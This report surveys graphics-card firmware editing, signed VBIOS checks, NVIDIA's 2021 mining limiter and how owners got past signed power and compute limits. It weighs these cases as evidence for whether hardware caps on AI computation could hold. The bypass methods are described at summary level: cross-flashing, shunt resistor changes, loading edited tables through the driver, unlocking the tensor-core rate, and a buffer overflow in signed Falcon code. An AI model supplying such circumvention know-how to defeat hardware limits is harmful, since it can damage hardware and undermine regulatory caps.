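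A graphical editor made modifying the BIOS even easier on Polaris cards. In *Modding BIOS with Polaris Bios Editor v1.6.7*, agent412 describes a "one click timing patch" that chose suitable timings for the card's memory. The patch added 1 MH/s per card. TechPowerUp ran a public database of VBIOS images, some of them modified. One entry, *NVIDIA GTX 680 2048 MB BIOS*, is an edited image with higher clocks, and its page lists the boost clock, fan range and power limits (170 W by default and 225 W at most).

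A BIOS image that worked on one card did not always work on another. nerdralph's images needed a particular voltage controller, which Asus did not use on its R9 380, and some cards had a flash chip too small to hold them. But once an image worked on one card, an operator with hundreds of identical cards could use it on all of them.

One reader of the blog did this with about 500 AMD S7150 X2 server cards, which have two GPUs each. Tighter timings raised each card from about 42 to 45 MH/s, adding about 1,500 MH/s across the farm, as much as 36 more unedited cards would have produced. The operator thought the cards could reach at least 55 MH/s but could not find a way to raise the 80 W power limit in their VBIOS. Even in an unsigned image, an owner had to find the right table before editing it. In *AMD Hardware GPU Questions*, a thread on the Zcash cryptocurrency forum, an operator with 135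 RX 480s was looking for people to form a small group to work out such edits.

Manufacturers noticed the demand, and Sapphire sold a mining edition of the RX 470. According to PC Perspective's *A Quick Look at the Sapphire Radeon RX 470 Mining Edition* (2017), it reached 24 MH/s out of the box, compared with 21.8 MH/s for the standard card. Sapphire offered separate versions with different makes of memory, which mattered to miners because some makes tolerated faster settings.

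By 2019, miners could often change settings without editing the VBIOS. Kryptex describes mining software with options that changed the timings while the card was running and raised the hash rate by 10 to 20%. Hiveon included a tool for the same purpose in its operating system for mining farms. In a 2021 update, nerdralph stopped recommending BIOS edits because changing settings at run time was much safer. A signature on the VBIOS does not prevent such changes unless the chip also blocks software from altering the settings after start-up.

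Nobody seems to have surveyed how many owners edited their cards, and the evidence is indirect. TechPowerUp counts 134,514 downloads of the Kepler editor and 173,143 of the Maxwell one, though some people will have downloaded a program more than once or never used it. Zoson's thread has about a million views but only 913 participants. The only evidence from mining farms is individual accounts like the ones above. Editing was clearly common among enthusiasts and well known among miners, but these numbers do not show what share of all cards ran an edited VBIOS.

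### Failed flashes, warranties and counterfeits

A bad flash could stop a card from starting, but owners had several ways to recover. The HD 6950 had a switch that selected a backup VBIOS, so the owner could start the computer from that and rewrite the first. An owner without such a switch could start the computer with another graphics card or the processor's built-in graphics. If the computer no longer detected the card, nerdralph planned to desolder the flash chip and rewrite it with an external programmer.

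Some owners also limited the risk beforehand. In the first test on the R9 380, nerdralph changed only the timings for memory clocks above the factory setting. If the card crashed, a restart would return it to a clock that still had its original timings.

Some Radeon RX 480 cards sold with 4 gigabytes of memory actually had 8, and owners could unlock the rest by flashing the BIOS. Wccftech's *AMD RX 480 4GB Retail Cards Have 8GB Of Memory* warned that the standard RX 480 had no switch to a backup BIOS, so a failed flash could leave the card unusable. TechPowerUp's *AMD Retail Radeon RX 480 4GB to 8GB Memory Unlock Mod Works* (2016) measured a gain that was small given the risk, from 23.3 to 24.7 frames per second in one demanding game.

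Hardware also failed in longer use. Tuzi (2018) tested overclocking, undervolting and edited timings for mining the cryptocurrency Monero in *Cryptonight GPU Mining Efficiency*, a master's thesis from Tampere, Finland. Many components burned or were damaged during the work, but this happened across mining experiments in general, so the thesis gives no failure rate for BIOS edits. Tuzi also warns that constant heat shortens a card's life and can start fires.

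Editing the VBIOS normally voided the warranty, but this was less of a deterrent because owners could restore the original image before returning a faulty card. *How to unlock kepler GTX 6 series BIOS & fan* (2013), by a member of EVGA's forum, recommends doing so. The manufacturer then had no easy way to tell that the card had been used with its limits off. A regulator who inspected only the current VBIOS would have the same problem.

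A rewritable VBIOS also let a seller misrepresent a card. After W1zzard's change to the X800 Pro, Windows recognised the card as the more expensive model and installed the driver for it. A dishonest seller could flash a cheap card the same way, and a buyer who checked it only in software would see the false name. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia vBIOS Modding Is Back After Signature Lock Broken* describes NVIDIA's later signature checks as a move against counterfeiters, and a reader comment below it recalls years of rebranding scams on eBay. Neither gives a number of cases. There is even less evidence about doctored second-hand cards, although a miner who sold a card without restoring its VBIOS would have passed on the edited timings and voltages to the buyer.

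## What did signed firmware change?

Signed firmware ended most unrestricted editing of power and voltage tables on graphics cards. It also left Nouveau, an open-source driver, unable to raise the clocks on several generations of NVIDIA cards. It was much less effective at protecting the first large speed limit that NVIDIA built on it, a 2021 cap on Ethereum mining. Less than three weeks after the first capped card went on sale, NVIDIA itself released a driver that removed the cap.

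### How a chip checks a signature

Unlike the checksum in older VBIOS images, which anyone could recalculate, a digital signature depends on a secret number that only the manufacturer has. In RSA, the scheme NVIDIA uses, the manufacturer first computes a hash of the firmware, a number that changes if any part of the file changes. It then calculates:

signature = hash^d mod n

Here d is the private key, a secret number, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The chip needs only n and another number, e, neither of which is secret. It calculates signature^e mod n and compares the result with a hash it computes from the firmware. If the two match, nobody has changed the firmware since the manufacturer signed it.

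Take n = 33, d = 7 and e = 3, and suppose the firmware's hash is 4. The manufacturer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, so the signature is 16. The chip calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 and matches the hash. If an owner edits the firmware and its hash becomes 5, the check fails. To sign the edited file, the owner would have to find d by splitting n into its prime factors. That is easy for 33, but NVIDIA's n is 3,072 bits long, or about 925 digits, and no publicly known method can factor a number of that size. (Real signatures also pad the hash, which this example leaves out.)

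The check is only as trustworthy as the code that performs it, so the first check has to run from memory that nobody can rewrite. Linux kernel documentation describes the sequence on NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A100 and the RTX 30 series:

1. Code in read-only memory inside the chip checks the signature on "heavy-secure" firmware, the most trusted kind.
2. The heavy-secure firmware checks the signature on "light-secure" firmware, which has fewer privileges, and starts it on another of the chip's small processors.
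3. The light-secure firmware runs the GPU from then on.

The first heavy-secure program, FWSEC, is stored in the VBIOS. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, FWSEC verifies other firmware after every reset, then loads it onto the GPU's internal controllers, including the power management unit. This happens before the operating system loads its driver. The driver then starts a second heavy-secure program, which checks the large firmware image that manages the GPU during use.

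An owner with full control of the computer can send heavy-secure code to the GPU, but the hardware runs it in heavy-secure mode only if the signature is valid. The CPU typically cannot load light-secure code. Some of the GPU's controllers also run unsigned code, but that code has no privileges and cannot access the protected settings.

The H100's generation and its successor, Blackwell, load firmware in a simpler sequence. According to Linux kernel documentation, the driver sends their dedicated security processor one message containing the location of the next piece of firmware, a hash, a signature and the public key for checking them. The security processor verifies and starts that firmware, which then verifies the next piece. Because the public key arrives in the same message, the chip must also confirm that the key belongs to NVIDIA, presumably by comparing it with a value fixed in the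 hardware. Otherwise, owners could sign their own firmware and supply a matching key.

### When NVIDIA began signing, and why

On 26 September 2014, about a week after launching the first GeForce 900 cards, NVIDIA announced that some functions of the chip would now work only with firmware signed by NVIDIA. Ritger (2014), an NVIDIA engineer, explained the change in *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, an email to Nouveau's developers. Ritger called the restricted set "pretty small" and expected it to grow with each generation. At first, it covered some settings related to temperature, according to Slashdot's *NVIDIA Begins Requiring Signed GPU Firmware Images*.

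NVIDIA GPUs had Falcon processors before Maxwell, and Nouveau's developers had been writing their own firmware for them. TechPowerUp describes Falcon as a security processor that NVIDIA added with Maxwell, but the new part was the requirement for signed firmware. That requirement did not apply to every Maxwell card. The GTX 750, from February 2014, was the last that did not need signed firmware, according to Phoronix's *Nouveau Re-Clocked With DRM-Next Linux 4.12 + Mesa 17.2-dev*.

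Ritger gave no reason for the change beyond "it is the direction the hardware is taking". The press has mostly pointed to counterfeiting. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* reports that sellers around 2010 commonly flashed cheap cards with the wrong firmware to defraud buyers, and that most fakes disappeared after NVIDIA began checking signatures, but it gives no figures for either claim. Copy protection may have been another motive, since FWSEC also helps set up a protected region of memory for video. Signing also helped NVIDIA and its board partners with warranty claims, because fewer owners could damage a card with an edited VBIOS and then restore the original.

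### Which parts of the VBIOS the signatures cover

Owners of GeForce 900 series cards kept editing their power limits, although the end of VBIOS editing is usually dated to that series. For example, r0ach (2014) posted a 220 W image for EVGA's GTX 970 on 7 November 2014, less than two months after the GTX 970 launched. With the driver's slider at its maximum of 110%, the image let the card draw up to 242 W instead of 187 W.

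The signatures on these cards therefore protected the firmware for certain functions, but not the tables that held the power limits. Later generations protected those tables too.

| Generation | Examples | What had to be signed | Could owners run an edited VBIOS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler and early Maxwell, 2012 to early 2014 | GTX 600 series, GTX 750 | Nothing | Yes |
| Later Maxwell, from September 2014 | GTX 900 series | Firmware for graphics, fans and some other functions | Yes, including its power limits |
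| Pascal and Turing, 2016 and 2018 | GTX 10 and RTX 20 series | More of the chip's firmware | Not by ordinary means; accounts of workarounds conflict |
| Ampere and Ada, 2020 and 2022 | RTX 30 and RTX 40 series | FWSEC and the firmware it starts | Normally only images with NVIDIA's signature |
| Hopper, 2022 | H100 | Every stage after the security processor | No well-known case |

Most of the last column comes from owners' accounts. One reader, commenting on TechPowerUp's report about two flashing tools released in 2023, said the later Maxwell cards were the last on which customers could write and install their own VBIOS. One tool's developer claimed "full access" on Pascal, "half access" on Turing, and access only with signed images on Ampere and Ada. The other tool's developer doubted that edited images would work at all, according to Tom's Hardware.

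Public documentation does not make clear exactly which bytes the signatures cover. Linux kernel documentation maps the VBIOS of the GA102, the chip in the RTX 3080 and RTX 3090. The only signatures on this map come directly before FWSEC's code. The same part of the VBIOS contains the program that configures the chip at start-up. The Linux kernel documentation's *Device Initialization (devinit)* describes this program as an interpreter that runs a script of initialisation commands, usually on the power management unit.

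The map shows no separate signature for the power, clock and voltage tables, but they may still be protected, because the documentation draws only on public information and covers what a driver needs. Signed firmware could check the tables as it reads them, and the trouble owners have had with edited images on these cards suggests that something does. A regulator wanting to put a legal limit in one of those tables would need NVIDIA to confirm that the check covers that table.

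### What owners could still change

The driver's power and clock settings still worked after the change. But owners of cards that accept only signed images could no longer go beyond the range in the VBIOS by editing the image, so many installed a signed VBIOS from a different card with a higher limit.

HotHardware blames firmware signing for the decline of extreme overclocking on NVIDIA cards, because the firmware controls both power delivery and cooling. But signing was probably not the only cause, since raising the limits on the last cards with editable firmware had brought only small gains.

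### AMD's route to locked power tables

AMD has published little about its VBIOS checks, so their history is known mainly from owners' attempts to edit the VBIOS on their cards. On the RX 460, only the driver checked the image, and the card itself ran edited ones.

With the Vega cards of 2017, AMD moved the check into the chip. A security processor on the GPU verified the VBIOS at start-up, and a card with an edited image no longer worked normally. Owners with administrator rights could still raise their power limits without altering the VBIOS. AMD's Windows driver looked in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, for a replacement for the VBIOS's power table and passed it to the GPU. AMD's Linux driver let an administrator upload a new table through a file.

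AMD left this route largely open for about five years. On the RX 7000 series, which launched in December 2022, the GPU's firmware stopped accepting replacement power limits above the factory range. Until then, the VBIOS signature had not protected the power limit, because the firmware would accept a replacement from an unsigned source.

### How Nouveau lost control of the clocks

Nouveau is a Linux driver for NVIDIA cards that volunteers and a few paid developers have built since 2007, largely by reverse-engineering the hardware. A card starts up at modest clock speeds and the driver has to raise them, which Nouveau's developers call reclocking. On cards with signed firmware, parts of reclocking needed code that only NVIDIA could sign.

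Skeggs, who maintained Nouveau at Red Hat, called the new requirement "inconvenient and frustrating" and worried that NVIDIA might release weaker firmware to the project than it used itself. Ritger did not expect that, and wanted to publish the same files that NVIDIA's driver used. The first files for the GeForce 900 series arrived in February 2016, about 17 months later. Courbot (2016), in *GM200/GM204 signed firmware for Nouveau*, apologised for the delay and explained that NVIDIA had built the loader specially for Nouveau. The loader could start only the graphics firmware, so Nouveau still could not use the power management unit.

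The two halves of the Maxwell generation are useful to compare because NVIDIA released them seven months apart and only the second needed signed firmware. *Status Report*, a presentation on Nouveau's progress, lists full manual reclocking for the first half by November 2016, but lists power management for the second as "stalled" while the project waited for signed firmware.

On the GeForce 900 series, the signature requirement kept Nouveau's developers from controlling the fan, though they could still change the clock. A faster chip with a slow fan can overheat. Phoronix's *GeForce GTX 900 Series Re-Clocking Patches Updated By Karol Herbst* describes code that raised the clocks anyway. Its developer intended it only for laptops, cards without fans, and cards whose fans had some other controller.

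Nouveau could also load its own unsigned firmware onto the power management unit of these cards, until Skeggs (2020) removed that option in *drm/nouveau/pmu/gm20x*. The firmware ran, but on most systems it lacked the privileges to do anything useful, and it replaced the VBIOS program that would otherwise have controlled the fan.

The next generation, Pascal, was no better. NVIDIA released signed graphics firmware for it, but Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source* reports that the release did not enable reclocking, so the cards kept their preset clocks. Phoronix tested four GTX 10 cards with Nouveau and found their performance "rather abysmal".

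The problem also discouraged work on the rest of the driver, since there was little point in optimising it for cards stuck at low clocks. In the talk *nouveau*, Red Hat engineer Airlie gave the missing reclocking as one reason the project had stagnated and said it had only one full-time developer.

Signing worked as a speed limit on GTX 10 cards running Nouveau, though NVIDIA probably did not intend it. Nouveau's power-management page still lists clock control for Pascal and its successor, Volta, as work to be done. Ritger had predicted in 2014 that Nouveau's developers would find any holes in the signature scheme, and they had the skill to look. But their users could get full speed by installing NVIDIA's own driver, so few people had a strong reason to attack the limit. An AI company held to a fraction of its hardware's speed would have a much stronger reason.

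Under Nouveau, a GTX 10 card started at low clocks and stayed there until signed firmware raised them. Unlike a power limit set through the driver, this limit survived a restart. A speed limit designed this way would still hold if a script did not run or an owner deleted a program.

### How later drivers moved more control into signed code

Since 2018, NVIDIA's GPUs have contained a more capable controller, the GPU system processor (GSP). In 2022, NVIDIA began moving much of its driver into GSP firmware, starting with data-centre GPUs. According to Airlie's talk, most of the driver's proprietary functions run there.

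In May 2022, NVIDIA published the source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs in the kernel. It could do this because it had moved what Airlie calls the "secrets" into the GSP firmware. Owners can now read and modify the kernel code, but the firmware still needs NVIDIA's signature.

Since Linux 6.7, released in January 2024, Nouveau has again been able to control the clocks on newer cards, using NVIDIA's GSP firmware for power management. Users have to turn this on for the RTX 20 and RTX 30 series, but it is on by default for the RTX 40 series and later. The driver sends requests to NVIDIA's signed firmware, which changes the clocks and voltages, so the signature requirement still applies.

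A speed limit would be more secure in GSP firmware than in the driver. An owner who rewrites the open driver, or replaces it with Nouveau, still needs the same signed firmware to change the clocks. However, that firmware also carries out legitimate requests from administrators, including requests to raise the power limit to the top of its range. NVIDIA would have to write any stricter rule into the firmware.

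### The mining limiter of 2021

In early 2021, Ethereum miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. NVIDIA responded by putting a mining limiter on its new RTX 3060, which went on sale on 25 February. TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* reports that when the limiter detected mining, it cut the card's hash rate from 40 to 45 million hashes per second (MH/s) to 20 to 25 MH/s.

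Memory bandwidth limits the RTX 3060's normal Ethereum mining speed. The card can move 360 gigabytes per second, which at 8,192 bytes per hash is enough for about 44 MH/s. A core-clock lock low enough to halve this would have ruined the card for games, so NVIDIA built a limiter meant to detect Ethereum mining and slow only that. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Clarifies That GeForce RTX Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter Goes beyond Drivers* reports that a YouTuber called CryptoLeo tested one shortly before the card went on sale and saw its speed fall from 41.5 MH/s soon after mining began.

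NVIDIA first told PC Gamer that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter, then changed this to "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver", according to *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. The company credited a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS. It also said that going back to an older driver would not restore full speed, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*.

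The first reports of a bypass were wrong. Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, explains that those miners were mining a different cryptocurrency, which the limiter did not slow. Then, in mid-March, miners found that the limiter did not work with version 470.05 of NVIDIA's driver, a beta release for developers. In a test described by Wccftech, one card mined at about 50 MH/s and drew 110 W. The test lasted eight minutes, long enough for the limiter to have taken effect, and other owners mined for hours. Reaching 50 MH/s takes about 410 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so the miner must also have raised the memory clock by around 14%.

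NVIDIA confirmed that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" which removed the limiter in some configurations. It withdrew the driver, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* notes that other websites already had copies. Nobody had broken a signature, and the chip and BIOS evidently allowed full speed with a genuine NVIDIA driver that did not apply the limit.

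Withdrawing the download did not stop owners of cards already sold from using version 470.05. In May 2021, NVIDIA therefore began shipping a revised RTX 3060 that needed a newer driver. It also introduced limited versions of the RTX 3060 Ti, RTX 3070 and RTX 3080, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate".

Miners then worked around the limiter with programs that ran with NVIDIA's signed VBIOS in place. In August 2021, the mining program NBMiner reached about 70% of full speed on the limited cards. Other programs mined Ethereum and a second cryptocurrency at the same time, which used the capacity the limiter held back. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full Ethereum speed on most limited cards, though not at first on those with the newest version of the limiter.

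| Date | What changed | Ethereum mining speed on affected cards |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limiter | About half |
| March 2021 | NVIDIA releases driver 470.05 | Full, on the original RTX 3060 |
| May 2021 | Revised RTX 3060 and three more limited models | About half |
| August 2021 | NBMiner partly avoids detection | About 70% |
| May 2022 | NiceHash avoids the limit | Full, on most models |
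| October 2022 | NVIDIA drops the limiter from its driver | Full |

The limiter had no purpose by October 2022, because Ethereum had stopped paying for mining the month before. On the revised cards, it had held mining to about half speed for roughly three months and below full speed for about a year. That was long enough to reduce what miners could earn from these cards during part of a boom, but a legal cap on AI computation would have to last much longer.

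The two failures had different causes. NVIDIA's mistake with driver 470.05 could have undone any kind of limit that a driver can switch off. The later bypasses worked because the limiter applied to only one kind of program, and miners could change how their program behaved until the limiter no longer detected it. A cap meant to slow AI workloads while leaving graphics at full speed would have the same weakness. Capping every calculation would avoid it, but would also slow games and scientific programs that run on the same hardware.

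### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the manufacturer's private key approved a file, and that nobody has changed the file since. It cannot show that the file contains the limit a regulator expects, so the regulator would have to inspect each release, including those meant only for developers, or rely on the manufacturer to do so.

Signed code can also contain mistakes. TechSpot's *This mod lets Nvidia GeForce owners run a custom VBIOS* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a developer released tools that run a modified VBIOS on RTX 30, 40 and 50 cards without writing it to the card. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* reports a firmware exploit that removes a half-speed limit on AI arithmetic.

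When the manufacturer fixes a mistake in its firmware, the old version still has a valid signature. The chip therefore also needs a way to reject old versions, such as a minimum version number that can only go up. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers who use the company's confidential-computing features that downgrading the H100 generation's server firmware from version 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". That wording leaves open whether the hardware would block an attempt.

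A signature does not by itself tie firmware to one model of card. An OSnews reader points out that all NVIDIA cards of a generation share a signing key, so a VBIOS for a card with a high power limit also passes the signature check on a card with a low one. Blocking it on the second card requires a separate check of the card's identity.

Some things that determine a GPU's speed are outside the signed file, including the administrator's settings and the resistors used to measure current. If someone alters those resistors, the signed firmware still runs as NVIDIA wrote it, but it enforces the power limit using a false reading.

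## How have owners got past signed limits?

In the public cases, owners have got past signed limits without breaking NVIDIA's signature scheme. They installed a different signed file, falsified a sensor reading, found a route that the signature check did not cover, or exploited mistakes in NVIDIA's own code and circuits. Most of these methods became public in 2026. Some add only a few per cent to clock speed, while one raised the rate of a common kind of arithmetic 32-fold.

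### Another approved image

An owner who wants more power can cross-flash a card by installing the signed VBIOS of a model with a higher limit.

In a 2023 discussion on TechPowerUp, the owner of a Gainward RTX 2080 Ti with a limit of about 300 W reported installing a 380 W BIOS image from another brand, KFA2. The same owner knew of a 2,000 W image, effectively no limit, but did not dare to use it. Another owner was thinking of putting a 400 W image on a 350 W RTX 3080 Ti.

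None of these owners reported how much speed they gained. By the cube rule, raising the power limit from 300 to 380 W would increase the clock by about 8%, and going from 350 to 400 W would increase it by about 5%. A card that already slows down because of heat would gain nothing. The new image may also not suit the board. Veii, who wrote one of the flashing tools, warned that the card being flashed and the card the image came from usually need matching display outputs, and that parts of the GPU may stop working.

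NVIDIA's flashing program normally refuses an image made for another company's card. In 2023, the developers Veii and Kefinator independently released tools, OMGVflash and NVflashk, that skip this check and make cross-flashing possible even on the RTX 4090. TechPowerUp described the signature lock as "broken" in its headline, and OSnews repeated the claim that owners could now modify the VBIOS as they liked on cards up to the RTX 20 series.

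An OSnews reader objected that the tools had defeated only the much weaker of two checks. The flashing program on the owner's computer runs one, and the chip runs the other when it starts. The tools removed the first, so they could write almost any file to the card, but the chip still checked the signature and would not run an edited file. The reader argued that if someone had really broken the signing, Nouveau's developers could have gone back to writing their own firmware.

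The objection fits what both developers said about the RTX 30 and 40 series. Veii also explained that the flashing tool only passes the file on, and that Falcon can still reject it. The situation with older cards is less clear, because Veii's account of the GTX 10 and RTX 20 series contradicts the reader's.

Cross-flashing cannot add processor blocks, because fuses set their number. A valid signature also doesn't guarantee that a chip will run an image from a very different product. Veii described a small group's experiments with professional and engineering cards in which Falcon rejected the images, mostly because their VBIOS version was newer.

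A limit in a signed VBIOS therefore holds only if NVIDIA has not signed a looser image that the same chip will run. If NVIDIA sold capped cards in one country and uncapped ones in another, every uncapped image would be a possible way around the cap.

### The current sensor

A shunt modification defeats the power limit without touching the firmware. The firmware assumes that the resistors used to measure current, called shunts, still have their original values. If the owner lowers the resistance, the card under-reports its power draw:

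true power = reported power × (original resistance / new resistance)

If the resistance falls by a third, a supply line carrying 240 W appears to carry only 160 W. A card modified this way on all its supply lines would draw 675 W before the firmware enforced a 450 W limit.

By the cube rule, 50% more power allows a clock about 14% higher. The card would often gain less, because the highest voltage on its voltage-frequency curve also limits the clock. The owner has to alter the circuit board, which can damage the card and gives the manufacturer a reason to refuse a warranty claim. Any protection that relies on the same reading also becomes less sensitive.

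Shunt modifications and special VBIOS images made for extreme overclocking used to be among the usual ways to raise a power limit by a large amount, according to *Утилита mVolt+ обходит ограничения VBIOS для архитектуры Nvidia Blackwell* (Dexter, 2026), a Russian news report on a newer software tool.

NVIDIA cannot restore the resistor with an update. A signed firmware report would not reveal the change either, since the firmware is genuine. However, a power meter outside the card would show the true draw. An inspector could also compare cards of the same model. One that reports 450 W at a clock where the others draw 675 W has probably been altered. A 10% change would be much harder to spot, given how much power draw varies between normal cards.

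### The loading path

The signature protects the VBIOS stored on the card, but in 2026 a developer found that NVIDIA's driver could start the card from a different copy. TechSpot describes this as sidestepping the lock. The developer released a VBIOS editor and separate loading tools for Windows and Linux.

The Windows tool uses an existing driver feature that looks for a substitute VBIOS whenever the GPU starts. The Linux tool uses a modified version of NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver. In both cases, the signed firmware on the GPU system processor (GSP) starts with the edited tables and evidently checks them less strictly than the card checks its stored image.

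The editor can change power limits, voltage ceilings, the permitted range of clock offsets and some protections against excessive current. It offers the full set of options for RTX 50 cards, but for older cards it offers only those the developer has checked. The table shows the reported changes in power and the increase in clock speed that the cube rule would predict for each.

| Card | Original limit | New limit or draw | Extra power | Cube-rule gain in clock |
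|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, edited limit | 600 W | 700 W | 17% | about 5% |
| RTX 5090, developer's test | 600 W | 800 W | 33% | about 10% |
| RTX 5080 | 360 W | 500 W | 39% | about 12% |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 185 W | 300 W | 62% | about 17% |
| RTX 4090 | 550 W | 671 W | 22% | about 7% |

The last column is a rough estimate. Near the top of the curve, a chip may need much more voltage for a small rise in clock. The developer also raised the RTX 5090's voltage ceilings from 1.11 to 1.15 V, which increases dynamic power by 7% at the same clock.

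The tools are free and avoid the risk of ruining a card through a failed flash, but the extra power can still ruin it. The RTX 5090's power connector is rated for 600 W, and some owners have reported melted connectors at factory settings. TechSpot calls running 800 W through that connector "a big gamble" and says warranty claims for modified cards are unlikely to succeed.

The same method can also tighten limits. The developer lowered the minimum power limit of an RTX A2000, a workstation card, to 5 W. Other owners want the tools for undervolting, because an edited VBIOS can keep a lower voltage that they would otherwise have to set again after each restart.

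NVIDIA could presumably block this method as AMD blocked a similar one, by making the GPU's firmware reject power limits above the factory range. The check has to be in signed firmware because owners of Linux systems can rewrite the open driver, so removing the feature from the Windows driver would not be enough.

### Settings the driver accepts

The Windows overclocking tool mVolt+ raised power limits without replacing the VBIOS. Version 0.36, from August 2026, added separate power limits for the core and the memory on RTX 50 cards. According to Dexter, some cards could then draw more power than their VBIOS was supposed to allow. In a stress test, an Asus RTX 5080 drew nearly 680 W, 51% above its 450 W ceiling.

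These settings have an effect similar to a shunt modification that lowers the resistance by a third. How the firmware came to accept them is not public. Dexter writes that an increase of that size previously usually required a special VBIOS, altered resistors or some other intervention.

The extra power added little speed. One RTX 5090 owner reached a core clock of 3.15 to 3.20 GHz at about 700 W, 4 to 6% higher than the 3.03 GHz reached using MSI Afterburner. The same owner found that a setting that used over 200 W more than an undervolted one added only about 10 frames per second, and preferred 2.7 GHz at 350 to 450 W for everyday use.

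As with the older BIOS editors, the gain was small because the factory limit was already high. On an RTX 5080 legally limited to 200 W, the same bypass would increase performance by far more than a few per cent.

### An unprotected speed setting

GeForce cards have long had a limit that directly slows AI arithmetic. When a tensor core multiplies two matrices, it adds up many products, and it can keep the running total as a 16-bit or a 32-bit number. The 32-bit total is more accurate, and most training uses it. NVIDIA limits this mode to half speed on GeForce cards, while workstation cards built on the same chips, such as the RTX A6000, run it at full speed.

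Tom's Hardware points out that the half rate appears in NVIDIA's published specifications. In the peak-rate formula, the limit lowers the number of operations per block per cycle and doesn't change the clock. Games rarely use the arithmetic it slows, so NVIDIA could reserve faster AI performance for its more expensive cards without making GeForce cards worse for gamers.

In October 2026, a developer called Zagitta released a tool that removes the limit from RTX 30 cards. According to TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series* (2026), the tool changes a speed setting in the chip before NVIDIA's driver loads. The driver then starts normally. Other developers adapted the tool for the RTX 20 and 40 series. The tool needs no edited VBIOS or forged signature, though Tom's Hardware calls the method a firmware exploit. The weakness seems to be that the chip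 lets ordinary software change the setting.

| Card and test | Before (TFLOPS) | After (TFLOPS) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti, 16-bit with 32-bit total | 59.9 | 111 | 85% |
| RTX 3090, matrix multiplication in PyTorch | 73.0 | 122.8 | 68% |
| RTX 3090 Ti, matrix multiplication in BF16 | 87.5 | 157.4 | 80% |
| RTX 4090, rate of issuing instructions | 165.6 | 331.6 | 100% |

*Modders Unlock GeForce RTX 20, 30 And 40 GPUs* (Harper, 2026) reproduces these figures from a social media post. PyTorch is a common programming library for AI, and BF16 is a 16-bit number format. The RTX 4090 figure is the rate at which the card can issue instructions, not its useful speed. An independent owner found that real matrix workloads ran only 12 to 34% faster on an RTX 4090. The developer of the RTX 2080 Ti version measured gains of 36 to 64%, depending on the size of the matrices.

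Other limits probably explain much of the shortfall. The RTX 3090 Ti had a 450 W power limit during the test, and busier tensor cores draw more power, which forces the clock down. Memory also has to supply data twice as fast.

In language models, prompt processing (prefill) became 14 to 36% faster, but TechSpot reports that token speeds (decode) "hardly move" because memory bandwidth limits them. Image generation and fine-tuning should gain the most. The change is free, though most versions need Linux. Zagitta thinks damage is very unlikely because the card's normal power management stays on, but the developer of the RTX 2080 Ti version warns that running tensor cores at full speed may damage the hardware.

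The limit on RTX 20 cards had held since 2018. This may be due more to low demand than to strong protection, because few owners had a use for faster training until running AI models at home became popular. The used RTX 3090 is now a favourite for running models at home because 24 gigabytes of memory costs much less on it than on a workstation card. None of the three tools covers the RTX 50 series.

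### The secure processor: the CMP 170HX in software

The CMP 170HX is the most useful case for judging hardware limits on AI computation, because NVIDIA deliberately made a powerful AI chip bad at almost everything except mining. It released the card in 2021 with the GA100, the same chip as the A100. *All GB/s without FLOPS*, by niconiconi, gives the original price as $5,000 and the memory bandwidth as 1,500 gigabytes per second. Each Ethereum hash needs 8,192 bytes, so that bandwidth is enough for about 183 million hashes per second.

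NVIDIA kept the bandwidth but restricted other parts of the card. Two versions let programs use only 8 or 10 gigabytes of memory. Only 70 of the chip's 128 processor blocks worked, compared with 108 on an A100. The connection to the computer was slow, and the card could not use NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs.

The most severe limit was on a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. On 32-bit numbers, it ran at 0.39 TFLOPS. The peak-rate formula gives the speed without this limit. Each block can perform 128 such operations per cycle, and the chip runs at up to 1.41 GHz:

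70 × 128 × 1.41 billion = 12.6 TFLOPS

The limited rate was therefore a thirty-second of the normal one.

Programmers could recover part of the lost throughput without defeating any security. If a program multiplies and adds in two separate steps, it avoids the slow instruction but needs twice as many steps, so its ceiling is half of 12.6 TFLOPS, or 6.3. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) reports about 6 TFLOPS for programs written this way, roughly 15 times the limited rate. It also reports that the card was about as energy-efficient as an A100 on memory-heavy work that fitted in 8 gigabytes. According to the paper, full recovery would probably be difficult because NVIDIA might have built the restrictions into the GSP firmware.

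Owners regained full arithmetic throughput about a year later. In June 2026, Jon Pry of Arizona State University published a paper on a flaw in Falcon's signed code. King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026) summarises the paper. The flaw was a buffer overflow. One of NVIDIA's start-up programs copied incoming data into a fixed-size space without checking the data's length. Too much data overwrote other parts of the processor's memory, which let an attacker take control of code running at the most trusted level.

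The chip correctly verified that NVIDIA's program was genuine and ran it. The program contained a mistake in the routine that checks the signatures of less trusted firmware. NVIDIA had encrypted the code, which makes mistakes harder to find, but Krohn (2026) explains in *FACEB13D exploit*, a talk at a hacker conference in Germany, that the encryption on test versions was weak enough for a group to read them.

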